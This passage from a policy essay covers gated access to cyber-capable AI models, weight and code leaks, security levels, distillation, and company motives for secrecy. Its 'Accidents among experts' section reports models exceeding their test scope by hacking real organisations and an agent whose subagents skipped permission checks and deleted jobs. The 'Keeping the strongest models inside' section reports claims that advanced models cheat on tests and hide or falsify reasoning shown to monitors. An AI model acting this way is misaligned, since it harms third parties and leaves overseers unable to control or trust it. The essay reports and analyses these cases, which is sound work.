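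### The three tiers of the Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic had run a small Cyber Verification Program for those people since the spring, with reduced safeguards on its less capable models. On 6 October it expanded the program to three tiers and added Mythos 5.1. According to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), it did so because the filters on its public models block most security work to stop criminals, but defenders need to do that work too. The table summarises the rules in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

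| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work it unlocks | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, confirming flaws | Authorised test attacks and writing the tools for them | Authorised test attacks on critical systems, such as power grids and interbank payments |
| Who may apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations | Organisations |
| Checks | Identity or business registration, a description of the work, basic account security | Also proof of past work, background checks and company-controlled devices | Also authority to test such systems and a reason the lower tier isn't enough |
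| Who reviews | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic with the US government |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, though reviews were taking longer | None |

Applicants for Red Team Access can prove past work in several ways. A testing firm can show a recognised accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a flaw. A smaller firm without either can qualify if it has been registered for at least a year, employs two certified testers, describes its services publicly, and supplies a recent report, contract or client reference with private details removed. A company's own team needs evidence that the company runs a serious security program and that someone with authority approves each test in advance.

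Some uses are forbidden in every tier, including extortion, election interference and the mass destruction of data. Anthropic normally keeps records of what approved users do, and it can narrow or withdraw their access at any time. The approval covers only security work, so the ordinary safeguards still apply if an approved user asks about dangerous biology.

The Hacker News reports that Anthropic tested the access tiers for Claude Opus 5.5 on 50 cybersecurity tasks. For users without approval, the safeguards blocked every task at the first request. They blocked 46 tasks for users with Defense Access and none for users with Red Team Access. With Red Team Access, the model completed 34 tasks, as many as it did without safeguards.

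The classifiers offered no measurable protection on these tasks against someone with Red Team Access. The main protection against misuse came from checking applicants and monitoring them afterwards. That is a good reason for Anthropic to make Red Team Access much harder to get than Defense Access, which unlocked so few of the tasks that admitting a dishonest person by mistake would do much less damage.

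Existing Glasswing members moved to Specialized Access. They and all the new users still had only hosted access to the models and received none of the core code.

### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI started a similar program, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026. Individuals could prove their identity on a website, and companies could request access for a whole team. Researchers who needed a model with fewer restrictions had to apply separately. In April, a week after Anthropic announced Glasswing, OpenAI said it would expand the program to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It also offered users in the highest tier GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model it had trained to refuse fewer security requests.

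Anthropic first chose about 50 organisations whose software many people depend on, and added individuals later. OpenAI began with identity checks that anybody could attempt, and said it did not want to decide centrally who deserved to defend themselves. OpenAI's method is fairer to unknown researchers, but an identity check only confirms who somebody is, so a criminal with a clean record could pass it. Anthropic's method was safer but left out almost everyone. The companies were also restricting different models, so their methods may have differed partly because of how dangerous each thought its own model was.

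By October the programs had become more alike. Both companies offered individuals a lower tier of access after an identity check and asked for more evidence before removing more safeguards. Neither gave its approved users the weights.

### Who decides in law

A company chose the users in each of these programs, but in June the government overruled one of those choices by letter. Lawmakers and officials have tried several times to settle who should choose the users.

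In January 2025, during President Biden's last week in office, the Commerce Department issued the first American export rule on model weights. It covered closed models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, a level no open-weight model had then reached. A company would have needed a licence to send the weights to most countries, with exceptions for companies based in the United States and about 18 allies. The rule did not apply to published weights or to any closed model less capable than the best open-weight one.

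Because open-weight models were only months behind, the second exemption meant the rule would have protected each model for a short time. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. Officials said the rule would have burdened American companies and offended friendly countries.

The 2025 rule restricted where custodians could keep model weights, but it did not stop foreigners from using hosted models. The June 2026 directive stopped foreigners from using two models whose weights Anthropic wasn't sending to anyone. The government had gone from restricting the core code to restricting its users, without a law written for either purpose.

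Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a process set out in law that is transparent, fair and "grounded in technical facts". Anthropic had an interest in more procedure because it had just lost its main product, but the June order still shows why procedure matters. If officials had been required to name the danger and compare the model's abilities with those of other models, they might have discovered within days that weaker models could do the same things.

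Several proposals in Congress would create a formal process. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal in September 2025, would require developers of the largest models to take part in Department of Energy testing before releasing anything, or face fines of at least $1 million a day. Officials could also demand the code, training data and weights, so the department could hold a copy of every leading model. A later Senate draft would let the federal government block models, and a bill called the Ban Superintelligence Act provides for permits.

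If officials could block models or refuse permits, they would be in the position of Dobrev's examiners. They would need a written standard for what an applicant must show, a deadline for answering, and a court or other body that could correct them. Without those, a statute would give decisions like the one in June a legal basis but would not improve them.

China has mostly controlled models rather than their users. Since August 2023, companies offering the Chinese public generative AI services that can influence public opinion have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. The rules exempt research and internal use. Officials have also encouraged developers to publish weights, and most of the leading open-weight models are now Chinese.

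The Chinese government is also willing to restrict exports. In 2020, during an American attempt to force the sale of TikTok, it added personalised recommendation algorithms to the list of technologies that need an export licence. It has since drafted export controls for AI. If those controls covered model weights, they could reduce the supply of new open-weight models more than any American law could.

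### Whether the programs chose the right people

Dobrev wanted to admit people who are smart, reasonable and responsible, but the programs of 2026 mostly admit people whom a company can identify and hold to account. An independent researcher who has discovered hundreds of flaws can't get Anthropic's Red Team Access, while an ordinary employee of an accredited testing firm can. This is unfair to the researcher, but a firm can supervise its staff and control their computers, and it stands to lose its business if one of them commits a crime. Since nobody knows how to test a person's intentions, accountability may be the best substitute available.

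Anthropic could base access more on merit at little extra risk. When a firm applies, Anthropic already accepts public credit for discovering a flaw as evidence. This is the best evidence on its list because outsiders can check it and an applicant can't easily fake it. Anthropic could accept the same evidence from an individual who agrees to work on a supervised computer.

The programs were slow to open to small applicants. Anthropic's largest partners were using Mythos before 7 April, but individuals could apply for a Mythos model only from 6 October. On 4 November, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which AISI found about as good at attacks as Mythos 5. Independent defenders therefore had 29 days of vetted access before criminals could download a comparable model. Even then, they had only Defense Access, whose safeguards still blocked most of the tasks in Anthropic's test.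 Individuals weren't defenceless before October, because they had less capable Claude models with reduced safeguards, and OpenAI's program had been open to them since February.

A two-day decision would have been quick enough in April. Most of the delay occurred because Anthropic didn't have safeguards it trusted, and the government caused some of it. Developers could shorten the next delay by setting access tiers and checking applicants before a dangerous model is ready.

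The rules have become fairer. In April, nobody outside Anthropic could see exactly why it had chosen one company over another. By October, applicants could read what each tier required, collect the evidence, and apply again after seven days if Anthropic refused them. But Anthropic still judges applications for the two lower tiers, and its published rules provide no appeal to anyone outside the company. For the highest tier, the operator of a foreign power station must also satisfy the American government, even though the attack it fears might target only its own country.

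Choosing partners by their importance also has drawbacks. A successful attack on the software of any partner added in June could be catastrophic. Choosing such organisations directs help to where one repair protects many people, but it favours companies that can already afford large security teams. A small town's water supplier would probably not qualify, though its customers would suffer just as much from an attack, and it may have nobody to install the repairs that the big companies produce.

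To find out whether the vetting works, outsiders would need to know how many harmless applicants a developer rejected, how long they waited, which countries they came from, and how many approved users it later removed for misuse. Each developer has these figures for its own program and could publish them without helping attackers.

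## Whether custodians keep the code safe

In 2026 the companies that built the leading closed models were also their custodians, and they employ many of the most qualified people in the field. Dobrev assumes that such people can hold the code without losing it or causing accidents with it. They have already lost code and caused accidents with it, though so far without a known catastrophe.

### What has got out

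| When | What got out | How |
|---|---|---|
| 2022–2023 | Google documents on AI chips and training systems | An engineer copied them |
| 2023 | Private details of OpenAI's technology | A hacker reportedly got into its internal messaging system |
| March 2023 | Weights of Meta's LLaMA | Somebody posted a download link |
| January 2024 | Weights of a Mistral model | A customer's employee leaked them |
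| March 2026 | Source code of Anthropic's Claude Code | The company published it by mistake |
| April 2026 | Use of Claude Mythos Preview, without its weights | Contractors obtained a key to the hosted model |

LLaMA, which leaked a week after Meta gave it to approved researchers, is the clearest case of a failed custodian scheme. In a 2024 study of how to protect weights, RAND counted one known case, "and arguably two", of a leading model leaking irreversibly. LLaMA is the known case, and a model from the French company Mistral is the arguable one. Meta and Mistral had both given copies to outsiders. None of the cases in the table involved a thief taking a leading model's weights from the developer's own computers. This is only mildly reassuring, because many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the most sophisticated state attacks they knew of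 had never become public.

The Google engineer, Linwei Ding, had worked at the company for three years before he began stealing. According to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026), prosecutors said he started when a young Chinese technology company was trying to recruit him. He took thousands of pages, including chip designs, about the hardware and software that Google's data centres use to train large models, but he took no model weights. An examiner vetting him when Google hired him in 2019 would probably have found nothing, because his reason to steal came later.

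A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors hadn't shown that Ding meant to help the Chinese government or knew that he would. The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, but Ding still got past Google's security. Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, reports a sentence of one year minus a day. Ding is appealing. Fear of prison may do little to protect documents that a rival would pay millions for.

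On 31 March 2026, Anthropic accidentally leaked source code by including a large debugging file in a public release of Claude Code, its programming tool. *Anthropic accidentally leaks Claude Code* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the file exposed over 500,000 lines, which developers quickly found and shared. Anthropic blamed human error in packaging the release. The code was the harness around the model and contained no weights, so nobody could run Claude with it. But the leak was Anthropic's second lapse in days. *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* (Nolan, 2026) describes how the company had just left about 3,000 files open to the public, which revealed that Mythos existed.

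### How outsiders reached Mythos

On 7 April, the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a handful of people in a private chat group reportedly began using it. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*, citing Bloomberg, that one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group used information that hackers had taken from another company to guess where the model was. Its members apparently didn't use the model for attacks.

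Anthropic later described what seems to be the same incident. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary of the company's report, explains that contractors at data-labelling firms had used a flaw in a data collection platform to get a key. The key worked for about two weeks, and Anthropic stopped the access within 90 minutes of learning about it. Although Anthropic had chosen its launch partners carefully, the outsiders got in through a supplier.

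The incident also supports the case for hosting. Anthropic could cancel the key, which left the outsiders with only the answers they had saved. Meta had no similar way to cut off people who already had copies of LLaMA.

Another disclosure shows that restricted access can reach far more people than intended. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters that block help with biological weapons did not run on the traffic of contractors Anthropic pays to rate its models' answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* puts the number of these contractors at roughly 50,000. Outside vendors had vetted them, but for many the screening could not have stopped even the less sophisticated attackers Anthropic worries about. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what they would have flagged. Anthropic later searched the transcripts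 it had kept and found no evidence of worrying misuse. The contractors never had the weights, but they had unfiltered access that Anthropic thought it had limited to a few trusted users.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights. They include exploiting software flaws, bribing or blackmailing staff, getting a spy hired, and handing someone a $180 cable that gives an attacker control of a computer. Protection against one method doesn't make up for weakness against another. RAND also defined five levels of security, based on which attackers each level should stop.

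| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access logs, a second step at login |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders, such as disgruntled employees | Few people with access, software that makes copying hard, two independent layers of defence |
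| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, four layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network for storage, supervision of everyone who enters, eight layers |

The limit on outgoing data works because the weights are so large. If each weight takes one byte, a model with a trillion weights takes up a terabyte. A thief could copy that in 17 minutes at a gigabyte per second, but would need more than 11 days at a megabyte per second, and somebody might notice in that time. Some of RAND's experts thought the limit extremely useful and cheap, but others thought it would fail and get in the way of legitimate work.

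They also disagreed about how many people should be able to reach the weights. Some insisted that a model can't be secure unless the number falls to the low tens, while others considered such a cut unnecessary or impractical. RAND suggests reducing the conflict by letting staff work with the model through software that never exposes the weights, so that far more people could do research on the model than could steal it.

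Limits on outgoing data are much less effective for unpublished methods than for weights. RAND's 2026 follow-up study points out that companies can gather weights in one place, whereas methods are spread across code, documents, messages and people's heads. An engineer who changes jobs will still remember the methods she learned.

### The level companies meet now

RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community. SL5 is still some way off. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first revision of detailed requirements for that level, dates only from May 2026.

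Companies rarely state their security level (SL). *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an analyst's 2026 essay, puts the leading ones at roughly SL3, with a few measures from SL4. *Security*, a researcher's talk published by the safety organisation FAR.AI, also relies on an estimate because no official figures exist. It mentions that developers sometimes still keep model weights on researchers' laptops, which would fail SL2.

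Anthropic has disclosed more than most. Its ASL-3 security standard, which it applies to its most capable models, is meant to stop criminals, activist hackers and corporate spies. Anthropic narrowed the standard on 14 May 2025, days before first using it. According to the changelog of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", while the new version excludes all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state. SL3 is supposed to cover insiders, so Anthropic was promising a little less than SL3.

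In August 2026 Anthropic wrote that no leading developer, itself included, could reliably stop nation-states or sophisticated insiders. It listed ten protections for its weights, including a requirement that two people approve access and a limit on outgoing data. Anthropic removed the caveats to six of them from the public version and didn't say which six. Hiding the caveats from thieves makes sense, but it also means outsiders can't tell how good the protections are.

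Anthropic does not expect to close the gap soon, either. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, as of May 2026, it doubted that isolated networks, which SL5 requires, would be feasible within one or two years. It set July 2027 as the target for a broad improvement in security. It also thought its systems could plausibly do the work of large teams of top researchers by early 2027. If both dates hold, the most valuable models will exist before the improvement is complete.

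This matters most if a state is trying to steal the weights. A custodian scheme at SL3 might keep them from a criminal gang, which would be a substantial benefit. It would probably not keep them from a determined intelligence service, just as security clearances did not keep atomic bomb secrets from Soviet spies.

### Copying a model through its answers

A rival can copy some of a model's abilities without breaking in by using distillation, as the House chairmen say major Chinese developers did. It opens accounts and sends the model thousands of tasks in the areas where it wants its own model to improve. It saves the answers, together with any reasoning the model displays, and fine-tunes its own model to produce similar ones. Learning from these worked examples is much cheaper than finding solutions by trial and error. The rival still needs a decent model and chips of its own, and it copies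 only the abilities that its questions drew out.

Anthropic treats unauthorized distillation of Claude as an attack, and its *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) covers it as one of seven areas of harm. The company counts an attack as successful if it collects roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and they make the copy noticeably better at risky tasks such as hacking. A rival who spread 10,000 transcripts over 500 accounts would need only 20 from each, and no single account would look unusual.

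Anthropic's main defence is to show customers only a summary of the model's reasoning. In Fable 5, a smaller model also rewrites much of the text that appears between the steps of a task. To test these defences, Anthropic fine-tuned models on transcripts with and without them. The defences clearly reduced what the copies learned about programming and hacking, but the results for biology were mixed. The company called its protection "not yet highly robust". The summaries also prevent honest users from seeing as much of how the model reached an answer.

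Limiting a model to a few approved users would be a stronger defence against distillation, since a company can watch 75 customers far more closely than 75 million. But Anthropic expects thieves to become more interested in the weights as it blocks other ways of copying a model, so a company that stops distillation will need to secure its weights better.

### How the risk grows with the number of people

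David Lindner, head of information security at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak of Mythos "was bound to happen", because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. The formula for independent holders, given in the argument for custodians, provides a rough idea of how fast that risk rises as more people get access. Suppose each person with access has a 0.1% chance per year of leaking the code. The last column of the table assumes that no one can copy the code alone, and that any two people willing to leak it in the same year will find each other.

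| People with access | Chance of a leak in one year | In five years | In one year if two must cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.0% | 9.5% | 0.02% |
| 200 | 18.1% | 63.2% | 1.7% |
| 2,000 | 86.5% | Over 99% | 59.4% |

For a group of 200 people, requiring two to cooperate protects the code slightly better than cutting the group to 20, and it lets a company keep the engineers it needs. The requirement is not enough for a group of 2,000, which is likely to include two willing people in any given year.

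The 0.1% figure for each person is only an illustration, because nobody knows the real one. Assuming independence also has several problems, mainly that many leaks have a shared cause. The mistake that exposed Claude Code would have exposed it whether 20 or 2,000 people were working on the program. If a flaw in the shared systems adds a 5% yearly chance of a leak, the total chance is 22.2% with 200 people, 6.9% with 20, and 5.1% with one. Below a certain size, then, a company gains more by fixing its systems than by removing people.

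The rule that two people must cooperate can also fail when the same thing compromises both. An attacker who fools one employee with a convincing message may fool a second with the same message, even if both are honest. Spies also seek out employees with debts or a grievance, so security depends more on the most vulnerable employee than on the average one.

Assuming independence can also make the risk look too high. Colleagues notice when somebody behaves strangely, and seeing one leaker caught may deter another. The formula also treats every leak as equally bad, but leaking a password to a hosted model does much less harm than leaking the weights. A leak in most years could be tolerable among approved users if the host notices quickly, but not among custodians, because a leak of the weights is permanent.

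### Accidents among experts

Custodians can also cause harm while keeping the code secret. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the model-sharing website Hugging Face. Anthropic then searched its own records for similar cases. *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents*, an analysis by the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, reports that Anthropic examined 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations.

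The tests measured hacking ability, so the models were deliberately run without their usual safeguards. They were supposed to attack only simulated targets, but according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), an error in an outside testing company's setup had connected the models to the internet. Other developers had similar accidents. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

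Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. The rate was far higher in a late July test in which AISI deliberately gave the models internet access. AISI ran one challenge 122 times with several models, and in ten of those runs a model took action against real people or organisations. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and an OpenAI model took the other two. In the most serious case, Mythos tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. The two rates aren't directly comparable because the tests were different, but the second suggests that a setup mistake is much more dangerous with some tasks and models than others.

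These were the people Dobrev would have licensed. They were testing for danger, as a responsible custodian should, and AISI exists to do such testing. A competence exam wouldn't have prevented the accidents, since everyone involved would have passed it. Better controls, such as a test network with no physical connection to the internet, might have prevented them.

Anthropic's August report describes an accident inside the company. An employee gave an agent an open-ended task on computers with very sensitive resources. Because of old instructions that no one had updated, the agent started other agents that skipped permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of other jobs. The company found out because the jobs were gone. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but it kept no record of these agents' actions that could confirm this.

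None of this is a good argument for publishing the weights. People who download a model can have the same accidents, often with less skill and no duty to tell anyone what went wrong. But the accidents are an argument against secrecy between custodians. Anthropic started its search only after OpenAI described its own accident, and it published the results nine days later. If OpenAI had kept quiet, Anthropic might not have known what to look for.

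### Keeping the strongest models inside

By November, some Anthropic and OpenAI employees thought their companies should stop releasing their strongest models, even through hosted access. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report, draws on more than two dozen people familiar with the debates. They said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed these could be released safely. Some wanted to keep future models for use inside the companies, while others wanted to stop training new ones. Some insiders thought the problems were fixable.

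The sources gave two main reasons. First, developers improve models by rewarding them for passing tests, and more capable models are better at cheating on those tests, sometimes by getting around safeguards. Second, researchers have relied on reading a model's written reasoning to catch bad behaviour, but the most advanced internal models reportedly hide some of their reasoning or write a misleading version for the people watching. The sources are anonymous, and outsiders can't examine the models. Still, the fear is easier to believe after a summer in which several released and unreleased models broke into real companies.

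An Anthropic spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company's responsibility begins in training and includes its own use of its models. The spokesperson also said Anthropic had delayed training a recent model to improve security. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

Anthropic is right about this, and its own accidents are the best evidence. Keeping a model inside the company would stop customers from misusing it and rivals from distilling it through public accounts. It would protect much less against theft, because the weights would still be on the company's computers. It would protect least against the danger that worried the employees most, a model that deceives the people in charge of it. Inside the company, such a model may have access to the systems that train its successors.

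Internal models may also get less protection than public ones. *Closing the AI Security Gap* points out that, for research, companies keep versions without safeguards and versions they have deliberately trained to misbehave. Some may never get a full safety evaluation, because nobody plans to release them. The essay proposes that companies list every internal model, automatically check each for danger, and give roughly SL4 protection to any that is riskier than their best public model. OpenAI already accepts in its policy that some internal models need extra protection, but only once they reach, or seem about to reach, its highest danger level.

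Companies already keep some models to themselves. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic has an internal model it doesn't intend to ship. The company called it one of many experimental versions it routinely trains, so the decision isn't evidence that Anthropic judged the model too dangerous to release.

One idea in Mills's account is to keep the models inside and give outsiders products for particular kinds of work. This is easiest in mathematics. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and other mathematicians can check the proof without access to the model. Most work can't be checked this way. If an internal model wrote a company's security software or advised its executives, outsiders would have no proof to check, and only people who already depended on the model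 could question it.

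## Whether companies withhold code for safety or for profit

The companies that own the leading closed models say they keep them private partly for safety, but they also make their money that way. Outsiders can't observe executives' motives, but they can compare the reasons a company gave before it had anything to sell with its conduct afterwards. OpenAI has existed long enough to make that comparison useful.

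### OpenAI's changing reasons

OpenAI started as a non-profit in December 2015. It promised to encourage its researchers to publish papers and code, and to share any patents with the world (Fortune, 2015). Elon Musk, one of its two chairmen, presented this as a safety measure. The Kurzweil Library's *Musk, others commit $1 billion to non-profit AI research company* quotes his view that if everyone had AI, no small group could have an "AI superpower".

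Three weeks later, OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, sent an email about an article on sudden, rapid AI progress. The text is on Internal Tech Emails, a website that collects executives' correspondence. Sutskever wrote that if safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help an unscrupulous person with enough hardware to build the unsafe kind. He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He thought that everyone should benefit from the result but that it was "totally OK to not share the science". Musk replied, "Yup."

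While Musk was suing the company, OpenAI (2024) quoted this sentence in its defence but left out the end. VentureBeat gives the rest, in which Sutskever says that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being "for recruitment purposes". So OpenAI's early openness was partly self-interested. But OpenAI made its safety argument for secrecy before it had any products, so that argument is hard to dismiss as an excuse invented to protect them.

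Commercial pressure came soon afterwards. OpenAI says its leaders realised in early 2017 that they would need billions of dollars a year for computing power. The non-profit raised less than $45 million from Musk and a little over $90 million from other donors. In 2019 it set up a company that could take money from investors.

OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, released in March 2023, left out the model's size, hardware, data and training method. The report cited competition and safety as the reasons, and said OpenAI planned to share more with outsiders who could advise it on what to publish. Sutskever told The Verge that competition was the more important reason at that point, though he expected safety to matter more later.

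In January 2025, days after DeepSeek released R1, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on Reddit that the company had been on the wrong side of history about open source. In August, OpenAI published gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. It tested the models carefully for dangers first, but competition explains the timing better than safety does. Open-weight models hadn't become less dangerous since 2023, but free Chinese ones had become popular. The gpt-oss models were also weaker than OpenAI's best closed model, so publishing them cost the company few sales.

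### Meta's case for openness, and its limits

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued for publishing weights in a July 2024 letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. He didn't want Meta to depend on a competitor's closed models the way its apps depend on Apple's phones. He also pointed out that Meta doesn't make its money by selling access to models, so publishing them wouldn't reduce its income. He expected more people to find and fix safety problems in a public model. He doubted that secrecy would keep models from rival states, because spies could steal a file that fits on a thumb drive.

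A year later he wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it made open source. In April 2026 Meta released a new model, Muse Spark, without its weights, though it said it hoped to publish later versions.

Zuckerberg had said in 2024 that Meta would stop publishing if a model became too dangerous, so his caution wasn't new. But in his 2025 letter he didn't name any dangerous ability that Meta had found, and by then the company was spending enormously on researchers and data centres. His commercial argument for openness works only while Meta has little to gain from selling its models.

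### Why Moonshot gives its models away

Moonshot did not respond when Krywko asked about its plan to publish Kimi K3. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Brookings Institution, told him that such companies "still make money in a number of ways". Moonshot can keep selling subscriptions and hosted access after other companies offer the same model. Those companies can run it on computers that Moonshot can't afford, or can't buy because of American export controls. A small developer can therefore reach far more users by publishing its weights than by hosting the model alone. Publishing also fits Xi Jinping's call, at a 2026 conference in Shanghai, for open source and sharing.

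A company that is behind its competitors has more to gain from publishing, and less to lose, than one that is ahead. This explains a good deal of what OpenAI, Meta and Moonshot have done. It doesn't show that their safety arguments are insincere, because people can honestly disagree about how dangerous a model is. But when Anthropic restricts one model and Moonshot publishes another that is about as good at hacking, each company's judgement of the risk also suits its business.

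### What the transparency index measures

Publishing weights is only one kind of openness. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025), the latest edition, scores 13 companies on whether they disclose 100 items of information. Of these, 34 concern what goes into a model, such as data, labour, computing power and energy. The rest concern the model itself, including its abilities and risks, and what happens after release, such as how people use it.

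| Group | Companies | Average score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Top | IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs | 78 |
| Middle | Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta, Alibaba | 36 |
| Bottom | Mistral, Midjourney, xAI | 15 |

The 13 companies averaged about 41 points, down from 58 in 2024. OpenAI lost 14 points, Meta 29 and Mistral 37. Some of the fall is hard to interpret because Wan and colleagues changed the questions and made several stricter. Companies also cooperated less. Only 30% of those contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before, and the researchers had to collect the information about Anthropic themselves.

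Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) notes that the five companies with open-weight models scored higher on average than the eight with closed ones, but IBM and AI21 Labs account for much of that difference. DeepSeek scored 32 and Alibaba 26, so a company can release its weights and still disclose little about how it made them.

The low scores are better evidence of commercial secrecy than of caution. According to Stanford HAI, a research institute at the same university, the 13 companies share little or nothing about the environmental impact of their models. A competitor could use an energy figure to estimate how much computing power went into a model, but the figure would be no use to a terrorist. AI21 Labs published its energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 and then stopped. IBM scored 95, so a company can disclose most of these items and stay in business,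 although IBM doesn't compete to build the most capable model and has less to hide.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Companies can also use safety to argue for laws that hurt their competitors. Bolt (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Push Has a Second Target*, accuses the large AI companies of pushing for federal regulation to limit open models, at the expense of competition. In November 2025, after Anthropic reported that Chinese hackers had used Claude, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that people who wanted to regulate open models out of existence were scaring the public with dubious studies. Economists call this regulatory capture, which means an industry gets the rules it wants from the officials who are supposed to control it.

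Rules can favour large companies without mentioning their competitors. Suppose a licence costs every developer $10 million a year. A company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it on the licence, while one with $50 million would spend 20%. A rule can also demand something that only a company running its model on servers it controls can do. If the law required developers to be able to withdraw a dangerous model, every open-weight developer would violate the law on the day of release, because it cannot recall copies that others have downloaded.

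The companies reply that they have asked for exemptions for small developers. OpenAI proposed in 2023 that companies and open-source projects below a high level of capability should be exempt from the strictest rules. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered the charge in October 2025 by pointing out that start-ups are among Anthropic's most important customers. He added that Anthropic had supported a California safety law that exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue.

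This answer works for start-ups, but an exemption for weak models wouldn't protect open-weight developers near the frontier, such as Moonshot. Some people at the large companies do dislike open weights. Krywko quotes Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, who said a world dominated by open weights could become "a dystopian hellscape". But OpenAI signed the July 2026 statement supporting open-weight models, so the evidence doesn't fit a simple story about a plot to ban them either.

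Amodei has also called for a legal limit on how fast AI can improve itself. The rule would slow Anthropic too, which counts against the charge that its motive is profit. But it would also make it harder for rivals to overtake Anthropic with the same methods.

A law can have sincere and self-interested supporters at once. The economist Bruce Yandle described this in 1983 using American bans on Sunday alcohol sales, which pleased both Baptists and the bootleggers who sold alcohol illegally. Legislators therefore learn more from reading a proposed rule than from guessing why a company supports it. If they treat hosted and open-weight models differently, they should identify a difference in danger, such as nobody being able to withdraw published weights.

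### Observable signs of motive

The easiest thing to check is whether the material a company withholds is dangerous. Model weights are dangerous if they can help someone break into a hospital's computers. A list of the companies that sold a developer its training data might interest a competitor or a copyright lawyer, but it isn't dangerous.

Whether withholding costs a company money also helps show its motive. Anthropic sold no public access to a Mythos-class model for two months in 2026, while promising its chosen partners free use. Profit alone does not explain that well. But calling a model too dangerous to sell is also excellent advertising, and a company short of chips gives up little by not selling an expensive model. Moonshot made a smaller sacrifice when it removed hacking data from K3.1 Pro and accepted a lower test score.

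A company with a good safety reason should be willing to show what it withholds to neutral inspectors, who neither compete with it nor want to attack anyone. The inspectors must be free to publish an unfavourable verdict. Refusing doesn't prove a commercial motive, because inspectors can lose secrets too. In August 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its keys to public models and later probed its systems. METR believed the attackers had obtained nothing sensitive.

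### METR inside Anthropic

METR has had the deepest access of any outside evaluator whose results are public. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, it studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff did the equivalent of two and a half people's full-time work, interviewed Anthropic employees about 15 times, and saw internal data on training, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment except free use of Claude for the work.

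METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025, though METR wouldn't have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times. Anthropic could remove confidential information from the report but not conceal that it had done so. The report states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that these details might speed up its rivals' work.

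A company can have commercial or safety reasons for not helping its rivals. If it helps them, it loses customers. If Bostrom is right about races, it also loses time for safety work, and the rivals may take fewer precautions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) distinguishes between information that would help malicious people and information that is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. Anthropic could label each redaction in the same way, so that readers would know how much of the missing evidence was withheld for each reason.

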